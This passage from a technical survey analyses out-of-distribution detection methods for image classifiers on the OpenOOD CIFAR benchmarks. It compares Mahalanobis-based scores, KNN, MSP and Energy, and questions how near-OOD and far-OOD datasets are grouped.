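$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

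Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The OOD score of an image is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{MDS}} = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If the features of a class typically have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of 2 adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the distance in the first direction and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ in the second. For CIFAR-10, the means and the covariance matrix take up about one megabyte, a hundredth of what KNN stores.

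The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption. But with thousands of images per class, such a test can reject the assumption even when the departure from it is harmless, so the result is weak evidence of how much detection suffers.

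A shared covariance can make MDS rank images incorrectly when classes differ in spread. Suppose one class is tight, with a variance of 1 in some direction, and another is loose, with a variance of 9. The shared variance is then 5. An OOD image 4 units from the tight class's mean gets a distance of $16/5 = 3.2$, and an ID image 6 units from the loose class's mean gets $36/5 = 7.2$, so MDS ranks the OOD image as more familiar. Separate variances would give distances of 16 and 4, which is the correct order. But a separate matrix for each class isn't practical on CIFAR-100, where 500 images per class are too few to produce an invertible 512 × 512 covariance matrix.

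### Background features and the relative distance

MDS gives every direction in feature space an equal say, including the many in which ID and OOD images do not differ. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, showed this by splitting the distance into independent parts,

$$(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c) = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

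where $l_d$ is the deviation along the $d$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images were clearly farther from the class means than ID images. In all the others, the two groups looked alike.

The uninformative directions still add noise. If the features were Gaussian, each direction would add 1 to an ID image's distance on average, with a variance of 2. This Wide ResNet has 640 features, so the total would have a standard deviation of about 36. If OOD images were on average 30 farther away, with the same spread, the AUROC would be about 72%. Using only the 120 informative directions would reduce the standard deviation to 15 and raise the AUROC to about 91%.

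Ren and colleagues' solution is to subtract the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. OpenOOD labels the result RMDS:

$$S_{\text{RMDS}} = \min_c \left[(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)\right] - (h - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h - \mu_0)$$

In a direction where all the classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians are identical and their terms cancel. Where the class means differ, $\Sigma_0$ also includes the spread between classes, so the second term is smaller and subtracting it leaves most of the first. Up to constants, the result is a likelihood ratio that compares how well the best class fits the image with how well the whole training set does.

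In Ren and colleagues' experiment, replacing MDS with RMDS raised AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%, slightly above MSP's 80.14%. The effect is larger in OpenOOD. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 58.69% for MDS, not far above chance, and 80.15% for RMDS on the same three networks.

The subtraction could in principle hurt far-OOD detection. An image that is abnormal only in the background directions gets a large MDS score, but in RMDS the two terms cancel and the abnormality disappears. This does not seem to matter much on CIFAR-100, where RMDS also has the higher far-OOD AUROC, 82.92% against 69.39% for MDS. But with a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues found that plain MDS did better, at 94.42% against 93.09%. They suspect that fine-tuning had left few background features to remove.

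### Normalising the features for MDS

Müller and Hein trace many failures of MDS to the length of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, nearly all vectors have about the same length. In many networks, however, the lengths vary widely both between and within classes, which distorts the shared covariance.

On an ImageNet transformer, MDS partly measured the length of the feature vector, so anything with short features passed as ID. Rescaling only the OOD features showed this. Doubling them made MDS detect every OOD image, while halving them made it accept every one. It even accepted a vector of zeros.

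Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and does the same to the test image. It lowered the average FPR@95 of MDS on 41 of 44 ImageNet classifiers. The three exceptions include two transformers whose feature lengths barely varied in the first place. On CIFAR, the table shows average AUROCs over the six OOD datasets that OpenOOD uses for each benchmark:

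| Classifier | MDS | Mahalanobis++ | RMDS | RMDS, normalised | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.87% | 91.69% | 89.92% | 90.06% | 91.58% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.46% | 81.71% | 81.27% | 80.91% | 81.22% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, contrastive | 53.30% | 84.83% | 76.80% | 80.03% | 83.76% |

Normalisation matters most for the contrastive network, where plain MDS is close to chance. This supports the idea that contrastive training leaves feature lengths largely arbitrary. With ordinary training, Mahalanobis++ and KNN score within half a point of each other, so a few means and one covariance matrix do about as well as 50,000 stored vectors once the features are normalised. Normalising adds little or nothing to RMDS on the two ordinary ResNets, perhaps because its subtraction step already removes much of the same distortion.

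Plain MDS also varies widely between networks of the same design. Averaging OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 results over the same six datasets gives 65.8% for MDS, almost 13 points below Müller and Hein's ResNet-18. The same calculation for RMDS gives 82.0%, within a point of their result. OpenOOD's 58.69% for MDS therefore reflects the particular networks tested as well as the method. Normalisation might have improved MDS on those networks too, but this is only a guess because Müller and Hein tested different ones.

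### Other feature-based methods in OpenOOD

*ViM* combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, measures how much of a test image's feature vector lies outside them, and scales that amount to produce an extra "virtual" logit. The softmax probability of the extra logit is the OOD score.

*SHE* stores the average feature vector of the correctly classified training images in each class. Its score is the inner product of the test image's feature vector and the stored vector for the predicted class, so unlike the KNN score, it depends on the length of the test image's feature vector as well as its direction.

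*MDSEns* computes the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum of the results. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves this combination out of its experiments because finding the best weights requires OOD data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found that the weights changed substantially with the OOD dataset used to fit them, with more weight on early layers for some medical images and on late layers for ImageNet. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark, MDSEns has a near-OOD AUROC of 46.31%, which is worse than chance.

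*Gram* also uses several layers. It computes how strongly pairs of channels are active together and adds up how far these values fall outside the range seen in training images of the predicted class.

*RankFeat* treats the feature map of a late layer as a matrix and subtracts the component with the largest singular value. It then computes Energy from what remains, on the theory that the subtracted component makes the network overconfident on OOD images.

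*OpenGAN* trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real ID features from fake ones that a generator produces, and uses the discriminator's output as the score. The result depends heavily on the training run. On CIFAR-10, its far-OOD AUROC averages 54.61% with a standard deviation of 15.51 points, whereas KNN's standard deviation is 0.14 points.

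## How near-OOD and far-OOD differ in difficulty

OpenOOD's developers have used three rules to decide which OOD datasets count as near. In the 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues call a dataset near-OOD if it differs from the ID images only by semantic shift, and far-OOD if it also has an obvious covariate shift. For v1.5, Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR datasets by what the images show, and the ImageNet datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Researchers generally expect near-OOD to be harder, but the benchmark's ability to test this depends on which rule was used.

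### Three ways to draw the line

Under the 2022 rule, the same dataset can be near-OOD for one classifier and far-OOD for another. FashionMNIST is near-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits, because its pictures of clothing have the same plain background as the digits, but it is far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The rule suggests that far-OOD images should be easier to detect, since both their class and their look are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar look only helps if it affects the detector's score, and it affects the MSP score only by changing the logits.

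The content rule for CIFAR leads to the same expectation, which is a real prediction because Zhang and colleagues formed the groups without using AUROCs.

The ImageNet-1K split does not predict difficulty, because it was based on detector performance. ImageNet-1K has so many diverse classes that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which datasets are close to it in meaning, so they put the two datasets on which detectors performed worst in the near-OOD group and the other three in the far-OOD group. They later cite the large margin between the groups as a sign that the two differ in difficulty for all detectors, but their sorting had already determined which group would have the lower average AUROC.

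On ImageNet, near-OOD is harder partly by construction, but the rule guarantees this only for the average over the detectors consulted, so a single method can be an exception. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of the benchmark, RankFeat has an AUROC of 56.92% on near-OOD and 38.22% on far-OOD. The gap between far-OOD and near-OOD AUROC also varies by method. On ImageNet-1K, it is 9.2 points for MSP and 17.6 for ASH.

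Results for individual datasets show how arbitrary the line between near-OOD and far-OOD can be. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenOOD's results for each dataset as baselines for its own detector. On ImageNet-200, MSP has an AUROC of 80.38% on SSB-hard and 86.29% on NINCO, the two near-OOD datasets, and 88.36% on Textures, the hardest far-OOD dataset. NINCO is about 2 points from Textures and 6 from SSB-hard, so for MSP the biggest jump is within the near-OOD group.

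The 2022 and v1.5 rules also classify some datasets differently. For ImageNet, the 2022 far-OOD group consisted of Textures, MNIST and SVHN. The near-OOD group included iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, and OpenImage-O, which contains more varied photographs. In v1.5, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are far-OOD.

CIFAR is therefore the better benchmark for testing whether near-OOD data are harder to detect. *ExCeL* (2023), which introduces a score based on class rankings, gives the usual reasoning that near-OOD data are harder because they are closer to the ID distribution. It applies this reasoning to CIFAR-100, where several standard scores detect near-OOD data better than far-OOD data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still separates near-OOD from far-OOD by semantic and visual similarity for CIFAR and by detection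 difficulty for ImageNet.

### Origins of the distinction

Zhang and colleagues trace the near/far division to Ahmed and Courville (2020). They also cite that paper in support of splitting the classes of a single dataset, which minimizes covariate shift and so suits the study of near-OOD. Most OOD datasets in earlier work would count as far-OOD in OpenOOD.

In 2021, researchers built near-OOD tests either by splitting one dataset or by using a second one. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* splits CIFAR-100, with 40 classes as ID and the other 60 as near-OOD. Its far-OOD data are resized LSUN scenes, SVHN, Textures and random noise, chosen to share no concepts with the 40 ID classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* keeps CIFAR-10 whole as ID and uses CIFAR-100 as near-OOD.

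The survey also found that using Mahalanobis distance improved most methods on far-OOD images but made them worse on near-OOD images, which is a reason to report the two groups separately. The results changed considerably when the OOD images were resized or cropped, which suggests that the distance partly measured low-level image statistics.

Zhang and colleagues object that splitting one dataset into ID and OOD parts leaves fewer classes in each and makes the test less realistic. As a compromise, they include in every near-OOD group one dataset from the same source as the ID images. For the CIFAR benchmarks, that is the other CIFAR dataset. Tiny ImageNet comes from a different source, so it fits the 2022 definition of near-OOD less well.

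### AUROC on each dataset

The next two tables give the AUROCs that Denipitiyage and colleagues list for MSP, Energy, ODIN and KNN. The group averages match those of Zhang and colleagues. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the results are:

| Group | OOD dataset | MSP | Energy | ODIN | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | CIFAR-100 | 87.19% | 86.36% | 82.18% | 89.73% |
| Near | Tiny ImageNet | 88.87% | 88.80% | 83.55% | 91.56% |
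| Far | MNIST | 92.63% | 94.32% | 95.24% | 94.26% |
| Far | SVHN | 91.46% | 91.79% | 84.58% | 92.67% |
| Far | Textures | 89.89% | 89.47% | 86.94% | 93.16% |
| Far | Places365 | 88.92% | 89.25% | 85.07% | 91.77% |
| | **Near average** | 88.03% | 87.58% | 82.87% | 90.64% |
| | **Far average** | 90.73% | 91.21% | 87.96% | 92.96% |

For all four scores, every far-OOD dataset is easier than both near-OOD datasets, as the content rule predicts. But the difference between Places365 (far-OOD) and Tiny ImageNet (near-OOD) is only 0.05 points for MSP, 0.2 for KNN and 0.5 for Energy, all within the variation between training runs.

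MNIST contributes most to the gap between the near-OOD and far-OOD averages. Without it, the gap would shrink from 2.7 to 2.1 points for MSP, from 3.6 to 2.6 for Energy and from 5.1 to 2.7 for ODIN. ODIN's far-OOD results span almost 11 points, and its average of 87.96% is higher than its AUROC on three of the four datasets. KNN's results vary least, with a range of 2.5 points.

Results on MNIST are also among the least stable. Energy's AUROC on MNIST has a standard deviation of 2.53 points across the three training runs, compared with 0.36 on Tiny ImageNet. Much of the uncertainty in Energy's far-OOD average therefore comes from MNIST.

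With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the order changes:

| Group | OOD dataset | MSP | Energy | ODIN | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | CIFAR-10 | 78.47% | 79.05% | 78.18% | 77.02% |
| Near | Tiny ImageNet | 82.07% | 82.76% | 81.63% | 83.34% |
| Far | MNIST | 76.08% | 79.18% | 83.79% | 82.36% |
| Far | SVHN | 78.42% | 82.03% | 74.54% | 84.15% |
| Far | Textures | 77.32% | 78.35% | 79.33% | 83.66% |
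| Far | Places365 | 79.22% | 79.52% | 79.45% | 79.43% |
| | **Near average** | 80.27% | 80.91% | 79.90% | 80.18% |
| | **Far average** | 77.76% | 79.77% | 79.28% | 82.40% |

Far-OOD is now harder than near-OOD by 2.5 points for MSP, 1.1 for Energy and 0.6 for ODIN, and easier only for KNN, by 2.2 points. Each of the three reversals is larger than the standard deviation of the method's far-OOD average (0.44, 0.61 and 0.21 points), so they are probably not due to chance variation in training.

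The reversal depends largely on Tiny ImageNet being in the near-OOD group, whose averages combine two datasets with very different results. Tiny ImageNet is the easiest of all six datasets for MSP and Energy, whereas CIFAR-10 is the second hardest for Energy and ODIN and the hardest for KNN. With Tiny ImageNet as the only near-OOD dataset, far-OOD would be harder for all four scores, including KNN. Far-OOD would be harder only for MSP, by 0.7 points, if the near-OOD group contained only CIFAR-10.

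Of all the datasets, ODIN does best on MNIST and worst on SVHN, both of which contain digits. Excluding SVHN would raise ODIN's far-OOD average to 80.9%, a point above its near-OOD average, while excluding MNIST instead would lower the far-OOD average to 77.8%.

The near-OOD average is least representative for outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on the TIN-597 images. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, its near-OOD AUROC of 88.30% is the mean of 99.89% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.70% on CIFAR-10, where it does worse than MSP.

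### Why far-OOD is harder for some scores on CIFAR-100

With CIFAR-100 as ID, nine of the 20 post-hoc methods in the v1.5 results have a lower AUROC on far-OOD than on near-OOD, while only RankFeat does with CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this reversal. Their remark that near-OOD remains the harder problem refers to ImageNet-1K, where they had grouped the datasets by difficulty.

The reversal appears in FPR@95 as well as AUROC. On CIFAR-100, MSP's FPR@95 rises from 54.80% on near-OOD to 58.70% on far-OOD, while KNN's falls from 61.22% to 53.65%.

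The first experiments with MSP had a similar result. On CIFAR-100, MSP was worse at detecting random noise than photographs of scenes, although noise looks much less like a CIFAR image.

All the AUROCs are lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because the classifiers are weaker. They label only 77.25% of the ID test images correctly, so many ID images get low confidence, and OOD images can easily score higher. But every OOD dataset is compared with the same 9,000 ID images, so low confidence on those images does not by itself explain why MSP's AUROC falls by almost 17 points on MNIST but by 7 on Tiny ImageNet. With the CIFAR-10 classifiers, an MNIST digit gets a higher MSP than 7% of the ID images on average, and a Tiny ImageNet image gets a higher MSP than 11%. With the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the averages are 24% for MNIST and 18% for Tiny ImageNet.

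Feature length is the main mechanism researchers have proposed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, argue that an OOD image with an unusually long feature vector can score as in-distribution under Energy and the maximum logit, even if the vector's direction doesn't match any class well.

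Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's evidence comes from VGG-13, an older type of convolutional network without shortcut connections. Energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores on the OOD datasets closest to the ID images. On the farthest datasets, the best scores included ones less sensitive to the feature vector's length, such as CTM, which takes the highest cosine similarity between the feature vector and any class's weight vector. They infer the mechanism from which scores do best, and they describe their account of it as exploratory.

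OpenOOD's results partly fit this account. KNN normalises the features and shows no reversal. MDS does not normalise them, but it should still flag an unusually long vector, because such a vector lies far from every class mean. As expected, its AUROC is higher for far-OOD than for near-OOD. ReAct caps large features before computing Energy, which raises the far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 79.77% to 80.39% and shrinks the reversal from 1.1 points to 0.4.

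MSP fits this explanation less well, because it depends less directly on feature length than Energy does, yet shows the larger reversal. LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, also has mixed results. Its averages are in the expected order, with 78.47% on near-OOD and 81.53% on far-OOD. But Denipitiyage and colleagues list it at 90.69% on MNIST and only 72.37% on Textures, which is 5 points below MSP on a standard network. Controlling length may help with digits, but it does not make far-OOD images easier in general.

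Information lost by the last layer may partly explain the MNIST results. The classifier learns to separate 100 classes, and its training doesn't require the last layer to retain whether an image looks like a photograph. Earlier layers do retain this information. MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, detects MNIST with an AUROC of 98.21% on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and Gram, which also uses several layers, reaches 95.55% on SVHN. Both do no better than chance on CIFAR-10 images, at 43.85% and 49.41%. Digits are thus very easy to detect with a score that responds to low-level statistics, but moderately hard with one that uses only the logits.

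Methods that use earlier layers still do poorly on some far-OOD images. MDSEns has an AUROC of only 42.27% on Places365, and Gram has 46.38%. The scenes in Places365 share many low-level properties with CIFAR photographs, even though OpenOOD groups them with digits as far-OOD.

The choice of datasets may matter too, because Zhang and colleagues reused the far-OOD group from CIFAR-10. The distinction between objects and scenes makes sense for CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles. But CIFAR-100 has classes for cloud, forest, mountain, plain and sea, so a photograph of a valley or a beach differs less from its ID images. This may be why KNN loses more on Places365 than on any other dataset the two benchmarks share. It can't explain the reversal for MSP, because Places365 is the easiest far-OOD dataset for MSP on CIFAR-100.

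Known classes left in Places365 by incomplete cleaning would not explain the reversal either. If the test set still contained all 2,727 images of CIFAR-100 classes, and they ranked like ordinary ID images, removing them would raise MSP's AUROC on Places365 by about 2.5 points and its far-OOD average by 0.6. Most of MSP's 2.5-point reversal would remain, though a similar correction would be enough to remove ODIN's.

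Tiny ImageNet may be easier than a near-OOD dataset should be. Outlier exposure separates it from CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, probably because the network learns to recognize shrunken ImageNet photographs from TIN-597. A standard classifier never trains on such images, but the traces of shrinking could still lower its confidence. Cleaning may also make Tiny ImageNet easier, since it removes a quarter of the images for CIFAR-100 and an eighth for CIFAR-10, and those that remain may resemble the known classes less.

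None of these explanations accounts for all the results. The results best support the view that the difficulty of far-OOD images depends on both the images and the score. Measuring feature lengths and confidence on each dataset with the ResNet-18 classifiers would be a direct way to separate the causes.

### Pickup trucks and the two CIFAR datasets

Some near-OOD images are hard because they closely resemble the known classes. According to the CIFAR-10 description, "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100, however, has a pickup truck class. With CIFAR-10 as ID, a detector should therefore accept sedans and big trucks but flag pickup trucks as OOD.

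Like a bus, a pickup truck can have strong features of both known classes, so Energy is more likely than MSP to accept it as in-distribution. If the classifier confidently predicts "truck", both scores will be high. KNN should do no better if the pickup's penultimate-layer features lie close to those of the training trucks.

The benchmark counts accepting a pickup as an error because CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickups. That choice is debatable, since a user sorting traffic would probably be happy to have a pickup labeled as a truck.

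Pickup trucks alone have little effect on the results. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so pickups make up 1% of the OOD images when CIFAR-10 is ID. Even if every pickup outranked every ID image, they would lower the AUROC by only one point, whereas MSP falls almost 13 points short of a perfect score. Other classes, probably including buses, leopards and wolves, must account for most of the shortfall.

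The overlap between known and OOD classes is larger when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 is the OOD dataset. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks and buses, which resemble the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10. Those two classes make up 20% of the OOD images, compared with 1% for the overlapping images when the datasets are reversed. Most of the other CIFAR-10 classes also resemble classes in CIFAR-100. Cats resemble leopards and tigers, dogs resemble wolves and foxes, and horses resemble cattle and camels. By contrast, many CIFAR-100 classes, such as apples, clocks and keyboards, resemble nothing in CIFAR-10.

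The classifiers also differ, because the benchmark trains a new one for each ID dataset. With a tenth as many training images per class as the CIFAR-10 classifier, the CIFAR-100 classifier assigns much lower confidence to its own ID images.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are harder to tell apart when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution (ID) dataset than when CIFAR-10 is. AUROC is lower by 4.0 points for ODIN, 7.3 for Energy, 8.7 for MSP and 12.7 for KNN. KNN is the best of the four scores on this pair when CIFAR-10 is ID and the worst when CIFAR-100 is. One possible reason is that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 cover so many kinds of animals and vehicles that most CIFAR-10 images have close neighbours among them.

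### Grouping datasets by measured distance

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replace the division by judgement with a measured one. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, which turns both images and text into vectors. For each ID dataset, they compute four distances to every OOD dataset:

- The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the two sets of image vectors.
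- The kernel inception distance compares the two sets with a kernel function, without assuming that either is Gaussian.
- The centroid distance is the angle between OOD images and the nearest average vector of an ID class.
- The text distance uses the similarity between OOD images and descriptions of the ID classes.

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorts the datasets into near, mid and far groups. SVHN falls into the mid group for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, although OpenOOD counts it as far-OOD for both. It falls into the far group for a classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet.

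This method avoids the circularity of the ImageNet rule because it groups datasets without using any detector's performance. The order of the datasets is also fairly stable. Rankings from three versions of CLIP had rank correlations of at least 0.83 for every distance except the text distance, which varied too much for Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier to use alone. A second clustering algorithm produced the same groups.

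The number of groups is less certain. Three groups gave the best average silhouette score, a measure of how well separated clusters are, but it was only 0.46 out of a maximum of 1. On ImageNet, two groups scored best. The labels also depend on which datasets are included, since k-means with three clusters will always produce a near group, even if every dataset is quite far from the ID images.

Distance in CLIP's vector space need not match difficulty for a particular classifier, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge. With CIFAR-100 as ID, for example, SVHN is the easiest of OpenOOD's six datasets for KNN, the second easiest for Energy and the hardest for ODIN. Putting SVHN in a middle group would describe how it relates to CIFAR images, but would not predict how well any of these three scores detects it. It would, however, keep SVHN's results out of the far-OOD average, where a two-way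 split can hide that different scores do best at middle and far distances.

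## How the scores compare on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The two CIFAR benchmarks give four comparisons, near-OOD and far-OOD for each. KNN has the highest AUROC of the four scores in three of them. In the fourth, near-OOD on CIFAR-100, all four scores lie within about one point of each other. The table gives the v1.5 AUROCs from Zhang, Yang and colleagues, as means and standard deviations over three training runs:

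| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 77.76 ± 0.44 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | **80.91 ± 0.08** | 79.77 ± 0.61 |
| ODIN | 82.87 ± 1.85 | 87.96 ± 0.61 | 79.90 ± 0.11 | 79.28 ± 0.21 |
| KNN | **90.64 ± 0.20** | **92.96 ± 0.14** | 80.18 ± 0.15 | **82.40 ± 0.17** |

On CIFAR-10, KNN leads MSP by 2.6 points on near-OOD and Energy by 1.8 points on far-OOD. On CIFAR-100, KNN leads Energy by 2.6 points on far-OOD, but Energy comes first on near-OOD, where KNN is third, 0.7 points behind.

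Energy is not a clear improvement on MSP. It is half a point worse on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, half a point better on CIFAR-10 far-OOD and 0.6 points better on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. It gains as much as 2 points only on CIFAR-100 far-OOD.

ODIN ranks last in three columns, but it trails by a large margin only on CIFAR-10, where its gradient step hurts performance most. On CIFAR-100, it scores 0.4 points below MSP on near-OOD and 1.5 points above it on far-OOD.

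KNN's lead on CIFAR requires little extra computing time. Yang and colleagues timed the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2022 at 77 seconds for MSP, 85 for KNN, 92 for Energy and 267 for ODIN. Energy needs hardly more computation than MSP, so differences of 10 or 15 seconds are probably not meaningful, but ODIN is clearly slower because it makes extra passes through the network. KNN can be much slower with larger images and a larger training set. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that can increase the computation needed for inference on ImageNet by orders of magnitude.

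### False alarms when 95% of OOD images are caught

A user who wants to catch nearly every OOD image cares about one end of the range of thresholds, which AUROC averages with all the others. FPR@95 measures that end. Under the v1.5 convention it is the share of ID images flagged at the threshold that flags 95% of the OOD images, so lower is better. Denipitiyage and colleagues list these values for the same classifiers:

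| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.17 ± 3.92 | 31.72 ± 1.84 | **54.80 ± 0.33** | 58.70 ± 1.06 |
| Energy | 61.34 ± 4.63 | 41.69 ± 5.32 | 55.62 ± 0.61 | 56.59 ± 1.38 |
| ODIN | 76.19 ± 6.08 | 57.62 ± 4.24 | 57.91 ± 0.51 | 58.86 ± 0.79 |
| KNN | **34.01 ± 0.38** | **24.27 ± 0.40** | 61.22 ± 0.14 | **53.65 ± 0.28** |

Their paper defines FPR@95 with ID images as positive, the reverse of OpenOOD's convention. But their baseline AUROCs match OpenOOD's to the last digit, so the FPR@95 values very probably come from OpenOOD too and use its definition.

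On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the four scores rank in the same order by FPR@95 as by AUROC, but they span 42 points of FPR@95 compared with 8 points of AUROC. Of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, KNN would flag about 3,100 as OOD, MSP 4,300, Energy 5,500 and ODIN 6,900. MSP and Energy differ by half a point in AUROC but by 13 points in FPR@95.

On CIFAR-10 far-OOD, Energy has a slightly higher AUROC than MSP but flags 42% of the ID images, compared with 32% for MSP. In the original Energy experiments, Energy had the lower FPR@95 on all six OOD datasets, but the threshold was set differently. Liu and colleagues set it to accept 95% of ID images, so it depended on the ID images with the weakest scores. In v1.5 it depends on the OOD images that look most familiar. Some OOD images produce very large logits, and catching them with Energy means also flagging every ID image with smaller logits, even one that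 clearly belongs to a single class. The networks also differ, but the change in threshold alone could reverse the order of the two scores.

On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the four methods have almost the same AUROC, but KNN has a worse FPR@95. It flags 61% of the ID images, 6 points more than MSP and 3 more than ODIN. MSP, the oldest and simplest of the four, would be the best choice for a user of a CIFAR-100 classifier who expected mostly near-OOD images and wanted to catch 95% of them, though it would still flag more than half of the ID images.

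### The other post-hoc scores

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 post-hoc methods on the CIFAR benchmarks. Among these, KNN ranks first only on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, and it ranks second on far-OOD for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs for some of the other methods. GEN scores an image by a generalised entropy of its softmax probabilities. Its AUROCs come from Denipitiyage and colleagues because the v1.5 paper does not include GEN.

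| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMDS | 89.80 | 92.20 | 80.15 | 82.92 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 74.98 | 81.70 |
| GEN | 88.20 | 91.35 | 81.31 | 79.68 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.09 | 90.97 | 80.90 | 78.74 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 81.05 | 79.67 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 80.77 | 80.39 |
| DICE | 78.34 | 84.23 | 79.38 | 80.01 |
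| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.20 | 80.58 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 | 57.55 | 70.13 | 69.14 |

RMDS, the relative Mahalanobis distance, comes closest to KNN overall. Its AUROC is within 0.9 points of KNN's in every column and is higher on CIFAR-100 far-OOD. KNN's worst result is its FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, where RMDS does better with 55.46%, about the same as MSP and Energy. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, RMDS has a worse FPR@95 than KNN, 38.89% against 34.01%. Since RMDS needs only class means and two covariance matrices, while KNN needs every training vector, there is a good case for RMDS when a user must pick one detector for both datasets.

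ViM's results are less consistent. It has the best far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, but its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 5 points below MSP's. ViM measures feature components outside the directions in which the training features vary most. Because the CIFAR-100 training set covers 100 classes of objects and animals, near-OOD images may produce few such components, although these results do not test that explanation.

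MSP holds up well against the 19 other post-hoc methods in the v1.5 table despite its age. Only four beat it on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, six on CIFAR-10 far-OOD and four on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, though 11 beat it on CIFAR-100 far-OOD. Temperature scaling is the only method that beats MSP in all four columns, each time by less than a point. That gain depends on the measure, because its FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 near-OOD is 50.96%, almost 3 points worse than MSP's.

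ReAct, DICE and ASH each change the activations or weights and then usually compute Energy, so plain Energy is the baseline for judging whether the changes help. On CIFAR-10, all three score lower than plain Energy, ReAct by less than a point and ASH by more than 12.

### What changed between v1 and v1.5

The 2022 paper and the v1.5 paper report very different AUROCs for some of the same methods. The near-OOD columns give the better comparison because both versions use the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, although v1.5 holds out some Tiny ImageNet images for validation. Differences in the far-OOD averages reflect the replacement of FashionMNIST with SVHN as well as any change in a method.

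| Score | CIFAR-10 near, v1 | CIFAR-10 near, v1.5 | CIFAR-100 near, v1 | CIFAR-100 near, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 88.03 | 80.1 | 80.27 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 87.58 | 71.3 | 80.91 |
| Maximum logit | 86.1 | 87.52 | 81.0 | 81.05 |
| ODIN | 77.5 | 82.87 | 79.8 | 79.90 |
| KNN | 90.5 | 90.64 | 79.9 | 80.18 |
| MDS | 66.5 | 84.20 | 51.4 | 58.69 |

KNN's results hardly changed, but Energy rose from last to first among the four main scores on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, where it had trailed ODIN by 8.5 points. Its far-OOD average on CIFAR-100 rose from 68.0% to 79.77%. MDS gained almost 18 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, while its far-OOD average rose only from 88.8% to 89.72%.

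Zhang and colleagues mention fixing implementation bugs and refer to an online changelog. They don't say in the paper what caused either jump, but the tables contain some clues.

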